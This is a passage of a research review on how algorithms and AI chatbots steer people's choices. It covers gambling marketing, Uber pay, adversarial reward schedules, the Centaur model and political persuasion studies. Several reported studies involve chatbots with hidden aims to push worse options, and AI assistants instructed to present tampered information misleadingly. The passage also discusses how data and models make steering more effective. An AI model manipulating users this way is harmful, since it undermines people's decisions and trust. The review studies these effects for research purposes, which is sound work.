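Betting companies have detailed records of their customers' choices and a strong reason to influence those choices. Yet gambling was "significantly under-studied" at the start of the decade compared with other consumer behaviour, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis Report* (2026).

*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, by Rockloff and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 227 regular bettors in Australia, about half of whom had at least a moderate risk of problem gambling. For two weeks, one group opted out of betting companies' emails, texts and notifications, while the other kept receiving them. The news site Parameter reports that the group that opted out placed 23% fewer bets, wagered 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms. Rockloff says in the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding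 gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* that the findings strengthen the case for tighter regulation and potentially a complete ban.

The trial is good evidence that the messages increase betting. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected the harms they reported. The people who opted out stopped getting every kind of message, so the trial can't show whether offers that respond to a customer's recent bets have a larger effect than the same offers sent to everyone.

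In England, a problem gambler known as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its profiling and targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019, which he said had made him gamble and lose more. The trial judge found the company liable because RTM's condition had undermined his consent. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal set this decision aside and sent the case back to the High Court. It held that consent depends on objective facts, such as what a customer did and was told, and that a company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind.

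The appeal judges also ruled that the trial judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. They didn't decide whether the marketing had made him gamble more, so the appeal matters for the law on consent but gives no evidence of steering.

### Pay that drivers can't predict

Gig-work platforms choose which jobs to offer people and how much to pay, so they could in principle learn how little each worker will accept. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, an audit of Uber conducted with drivers and union organisers, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers in the UK (summarised by EWADA, 2025, a research project at Oxford). After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell and Uber's share rose. Uber took a particularly large share of expensive fares (University of Oxford, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves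 drivers and passengers worse off*, 2025).

The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, reports that machine-learning models in a University of Oxford study could no longer predict the pay for similar trips from past patterns. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

Unpredictable pay makes it hard for drivers to decide which trips are worth taking, but it doesn't show that Uber adjusts pay to each driver's earlier choices. Pay that depended on local demand would also be hard to predict with a model that lacked data on demand. The drivers had obtained their own records under data protection law, so they may not be typical. Because the audit compared pay before and after the change, other market changes over the same period could explain part of the difference.

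### What researchers would need to see

To detect steering at Uber, researchers would need records of the offers that drivers turned down as well as the trips they completed. If two drivers received identical offers and one accepted only the best, completed trips would show higher pay for the choosier driver, just as they would if Uber had learned to offer that driver more. More generally, researchers need to know what the system showed each person, what that person did next, and which data the system used to decide what to show. The proposed audit of reward histories would need many of the same records.

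Records alone wouldn't be enough, because platforms change many things at once. Bing was running its own experiments during the week that Nekipelov and colleagues studied. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and a third group would show whether adaptation matters. In the puzzle game, the company could pair each player in the third group with one in the adaptive group and give both the same easy and hard days. The easy days would be timed to follow the adaptive player's quiet weeks, not their partner's. If the adaptive group still played more, that timing must be the reason.

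Such a trial would measure influence, but researchers would need other evidence to tell exploitation from better service. Players who return because the puzzles have become more fun produce the same retention figures as players who wish they could stop. Researchers could ask players afterwards whether they were glad they had spent the time and money. They could also let players try both versions and choose one, much as players in the Google DeepMind study voted between two referees. The choice would be better evidence if the company first explained when and why the game becomes easier.

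## Whether steering grows with data and modelling power

A company that collected more data about its customers, or modelled them better, might be able to steer them further. But data can't make a random choice predictable, so even with a perfect model there is a limit to how far the company could steer them.

### The best possible prediction

Suppose an opponent in matching pennies knows a player's rule exactly. In every round, it can use the history of the game to calculate the true probability p that the player will show heads. It plays against the more likely side, so it wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Its average win rate is

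E[max(p, 1 − p)]

where E stands for the average over all the histories that come up. If p is 0.5 in half the rounds, 0.6 in 30% of them and 0.2 in the other 20%, the opponent wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 59% of the time. No algorithm with the same information could win more often against this player.

New kinds of information can raise the limit. Suppose that in the rounds where p is 0.5, the player shows heads 80% of the time after a slow previous move and 20% of the time after a quick one, and that slow and quick moves are equally common. An opponent that times the player's moves wins 80% of these rounds instead of 50%, and 74% of all rounds.

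More data of the same kind brings smaller gains. The opponent doesn't need to know p exactly, only which side is more likely. Suppose p is 0.6 in some situation, and the opponent goes by whichever side the player has shown more often in that situation before:

| Earlier occasions | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 53.7% |
| 25 | 56.9% |
| 101 | 59.6% |
| No limit | 60.0% |

After 101 occasions, all the data in the world would add only 0.4 points.

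Nobody knows how close current models are to the limit on predicting real people's choices. The standard models are well short of it in the four-option bandit task, where a network with a more flexible memory predicted clearly more choices than they did.

### Why steering has a different limit

An algorithm that steers also affects which histories come up. Consider a person choosing between two options who repeats a rewarded choice 90% of the time and picks at random after an unrewarded one. If the algorithm never lets the person find a reward on the non-target option, then

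share of target choices = 0.5 + 0.4 × (target rewards found per trial)

because each reward raises the chance that the next choice is the target from 50% to 90%. The table compares three ways of giving out rewards to this person:

| Rewards | Next choices a perfect model predicts | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of choices, at random | 60% | 50% |
| 25 in 100 trials, all found on the target | 60% | 60% |
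| Every target choice, and no others | 83% | 83% |

The person follows the same rule in every row, and the algorithm knows that rule perfectly. In the second row, the algorithm steers the person without making them more predictable. In the third, it has more rewards to give, so it can keep the person in the situation where they are easiest to predict. How far an algorithm can steer people therefore depends on how strongly they respond to rewards and what the algorithm controls, as well as on how well it can predict them.

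Both RaCaS and the trained adversary steered real people further than this with 25 rewards, reaching about 70%. One likely reason is that a reward affects more than the next choice.

### What the right model is worth

Having roughly the right model of the learner makes a large difference, at least in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on simulated Q-learners and another on a network that imitated people, then swapped them. The table shows how often each learner chose the target:

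| Adversary trained on | Against Q-learners | Against the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| The imitation of people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Using the wrong adversary lowered performance by about 18 points in each case. Both adversaries still did better than 50%, perhaps because some tactics, such as hiding the other option's rewards, work to some extent on any learner that responds to reward.

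The swap compares a suitable model with one of a different kind of learner, so it doesn't show how much an adversary would gain from improving a model that was already about right. Researchers could test this by training the same network on records from 50, 100, 200 and 484 people, then training an adversary on each version. The gains from more data might well shrink as they do for prediction, since an adversary also needs only a rough estimate of when a person is likely to choose the target.

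More records of ordinary play may not help much with the situations an adversary creates. Even ten times as many would include only about five people who happened to get a reward from each of their first five choices. Records of people who have already faced an adversary would be far more useful.

### A planner retrained on better data

The best test so far of whether such records help is the retraining of the common-pool planner, described in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added records of 453 groups to their data, including groups that had played under the first planner and under the simple rule distilled from it. They trained new virtual players on all the data, then trained a new planner on those players.

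Groups had earned similar amounts under the first planner and the simple rule, with 40 groups under each. Groups earned more under the retrained planner than under the simple rule, with 80 groups under each (z = 2.35, p ≈ 0.02). This z-score implies that a randomly chosen group under the retrained planner would earn more than one under the simple rule about 61% of the time.

This result fits the idea that better data leads to better steering, but the second comparison also had twice as many groups. If the first planner had beaten the simple rule by as much as the second did, an experiment with 40 groups each would typically have given a z-score of about 1.7, which isn't significant. The first planner may therefore have had the same advantage undetected. Koster and colleagues didn't test the two planners side by side, so we can't tell how much retraining added.

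### A hand-written program and a trained one

In the task with two equal options, RaCaS, a hand-written program, did about as well as a trained adversary (69.8% and 70% target choices), although only the adversary used a model of the learner. If steering simply grew with data and modelling power, the adversary should have done better.

Nobody has compared the two directly. They were tested on different participants, recruited at different times, who might have differed in how attentive or easily bored they were. Chance also makes the comparison imprecise. If the bias varied between people as much under the adversary as under RaCaS, the true difference could be more than 3 points in either direction.

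RaCaS also relied on prior knowledge, since its designers drew on psychology and colleagues' reactions to earlier schedules. The adversary learned comparable tactics from records alone, which matters for tasks where nobody has good intuitions.

The similar results could mean that both programs were close to the most that 25 rewards can achieve. Or both may have fallen well short, since the adversary did better against its own learner model than against people. That learner model was tiny by current standards, so we can infer little from its result about what a much larger model could do.

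### One model for many experiments

Centaur, the language model that failed some of the tests in which it played by itself, is the most ambitious attempt to predict human choices in general. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe building it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They turned the records of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and over 10 million choices, into text and trained Llama to predict each choice. They trained only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, which took about five days on a single processor.

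The table shows the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| A bandit task with three options, not in the training data | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. In the bottom row, which matters more for steering, the specialised model handled the third option poorly and did little better than guessing (0.33), but Centaur predicted these choices as well as those in experiments it was trained on. The 2020 adversary needed hundreds of records from the task it was going to manipulate. With a general model, someone might be able to build an adversary for a task that nobody had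 recorded.

Such an adversary would train on Centaur's choices, and the evidence conflicts on how closely those match people's. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people in one task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the same task, Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. They could both be right if Centaur explores about as much as people on average but doesn't adjust to the number of choices left. An adversary trained on it would then mispredict when people are most willing to try the other option.

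Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. Players have to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur played by itself, it made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning the correct one.

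Other critics doubt that Centaur models thinking at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, and that it could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on transcripts with the task instructions removed or replaced by misleading ones, and concluded that its understanding of instructions is fundamentally limited. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that in one well-known task, Centaur reproduces the mix of people who plan ahead and people who just repeat rewarded choices, but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

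These objections matter less for steering than for psychology, because an adversary doesn't need a theory of cognition. They still matter for steering if Centaur predicts ordinary choices from regularities that disappear when someone changes the rewards. The most direct test would be to train an adversary on Centaur and try it on people, which none of these studies did.

### Rough models that still influence people

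Algorithms can also influence decisions through explanations and conversation. The study of altered AI explanations gives some idea of how accurate a model of people has to be. Li and Yin trained a separate model for each of their four tasks. The table shows how well each one predicted people's decisions, and whether the altered explanations had the intended effect:

| Judgement | People in the training data | Decisions predicted correctly | Less fair? | More accurate? |
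|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone has a high income | 78 | 74% | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 80 | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a text is biased | 72 | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a text is toxic | 42 | 76% | Marginally | No |

The least accurate model still influenced people in both directions, while a more accurate one had little effect on judgements of toxicity. Four tasks are too few to reveal a trend, and they differed in other ways. For example, people already judged toxicity correctly over 80% of the time, which left less room for improvement. But the results show that someone can shift decisions using a model that was trained on fewer than 100 people and is wrong a third of the time.

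*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested whether psychological expertise makes a manipulative chatbot more effective. In the study, 233 participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three chatbots and rated the available options. The first chatbot tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The third had the same aim and could also choose from established psychological tactics during the conversation.

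Both manipulative chatbots had large effects. In the financial decisions, the odds that someone rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the second chatbot as with the helpful one, and 8.0 times as high with the third. If 20% of people had preferred the promoted option with the helpful chatbot, these odds ratios would mean that about 57% did with the second and 67% with the third. In the emotional decisions, the two odds ratios were nearly equal, at 5.5 and 5.7.

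Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall, but with fewer than 80 people per chatbot on average, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They call the findings preliminary because the decisions were hypothetical and low-stakes.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Research on political persuasion has separated size, training and personal data more clearly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much various changes added to the models' effect on opinions:

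| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model of what persuades people (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, averaged over commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

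The fourth change is the closest to a learner model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

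Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power among models they had trained in the same way, but they found no reliable trend among models that companies had trained in their own ways. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of its four models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google designed to be fast and cheap, was more persuasive than xAI's flagship Grok 4.

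Model size seems to matter even less for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether messages were coherent and on topic, and all the best models already wrote messages that were both.

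*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from writing faster and at greater length rather than from understanding each person better.

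### Conflicting results on personal data

Other studies have mixed results on whether knowing about a person makes them easier to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, the odds of persuading someone were 81% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information added.

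In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people rated personalised donation appeals about as persuasive as generic ones. Appeals written by language models did worse when they used false information about the reader, so a program that acts on a wrong guess about someone may be less effective than one that doesn't guess.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such disagreements may arise partly because researchers define personalisation differently. For example, knowing why someone holds an opinion may be more useful for persuading them than knowing their age and party. The paper's own study, run at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in the US, UK and India and covered public policy, finance and health. Results differed between topics and countries, and how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently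 predict how much it influenced people.

### Why persuasion is only indirect evidence

A chatbot in these studies gives people arguments, usually in a single conversation. An algorithm that steers through rewards affects the results of people's actions, and people change their behaviour as those results accumulate. A chatbot can succeed by telling someone a convincing fact they didn't know, which requires no model of how that person learns.

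Persuasion and reward control also use different kinds of personal data. The persuasion studies mostly gave models people's opinions and demographic details. A program that controls rewards uses the person's last few choices, which indicate whether they are about to pick the target. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, schedules that responded to these choices produced a larger bias than fixed ones. So although personal data had only a small effect on political opinions, a record of someone's choices may be more useful for steering them.

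Even the effects on opinions may not carry over to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign.

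The correlation between the AI's effect on opinions and its effect on behaviour was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, only a correlation above about 0.5 in the first experiment or 0.7 in the second would have been significant, so the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that whatever makes an AI better at changing opinions also makes it better at changing behaviour, let alone behaviour that people learn from rewards.

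### Control, time and the person's own tools

An algorithm with more data often has other advantages, and these may matter more. A large platform has a lot of data on its users, but it also decides what they see, and may do so for years.

How much an algorithm can do with its data depends on its control over what people experience. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products have a "glossiness" that makes them seem better than they are. In the model, this knowledge benefits users if the glossiness wears off quickly, so that they soon find out what they have bought, and harms them if it lasts. The harm can also increase with the number of products, because the platform has more low-quality, glossy ones to show.

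Longer contact gives the algorithm more data and people more time to learn. In the common-pool game, the retrained planner's advantage over the proportional rule grew across three games. Judging from the z-scores, a random group under the planner out-earned a random group under the proportional rule about 64% of the time in the first game and nearly 90% in the third. The planner didn't train further between games, so the growth must have come from changes in how people played. People's learning could instead weaken an algorithm that works against them.

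People can also use their own tools, but some obvious ones wouldn't help. A tool that counted rewards for someone facing RaCaS would usually have recommended the target, because the person's own record is biased in the same way as their impressions. Tossing a coin would have worked much better, because it limits any algorithm to 50% target choices, and people who did it would on average get about as many rewards as RaCaS participants did.

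More capable tools can also be used to manipulate people. *The Illusion of Choice*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested AI assistants that retrieved information from sources the researchers had tampered with and were instructed to present it misleadingly. The manipulation lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents decided on people's behalf, accuracy fell by up to 28 points, so delegating gave some protection in this artificial setting, but far from enough.

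### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could vary each of these factors independently in the task with two equal options. They would randomly assign people to one of the 32 combinations of these settings:

| Factor | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the individual | The program replays rewards it scheduled for somebody else | It responds to this person's choices |
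| Model accuracy | Learner model trained on 50 people | Same network trained on 5,000 |
| Control | The program sets the rewards on half the trials, and chance sets the rest | It sets them on every trial |
| Length of contact | One session of 100 choices | Ten sessions over several weeks |
| The person's tools | None | An explanation of the program's aim, and a button that chooses at random |

Each option would carry 25 rewards per 100 trials in every condition, and each reward would have to be worth more than a cent. The researchers would record people's earnings as well as their choices, since steering someone between equal options doesn't necessarily reduce their earnings. They would also measure how well each learner model predicted choices during the experiment, because a model trained on 5,000 people might be no better than the small one once the program starts creating unusual situations.

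The experiment would be large but feasible, given that the Choice Engineering Competition recruited 3,521 people. If the bias varies between people as much as it did under RaCaS, about 360 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of any one factor. Testing whether two factors strengthen each other would take about 1,450 people for an effect of the same size. The second test matters because a better model may help only when the program can respond to the individual.

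With the same recruitment, the researchers could compare RaCaS with a trained adversary, though they would need about 1,130 people per program to detect a 2-point difference. They could also run an adversary retrained on the first participants' data alongside the original, which would avoid the problem with the planner comparison.

If the more accurate model made no difference, the program might already be steering people as much as 25 rewards per option allow. The researchers could check by giving new participants 40 rewards per option and testing both models again. If the more accurate model then steered people better, the number of rewards had been limiting it.
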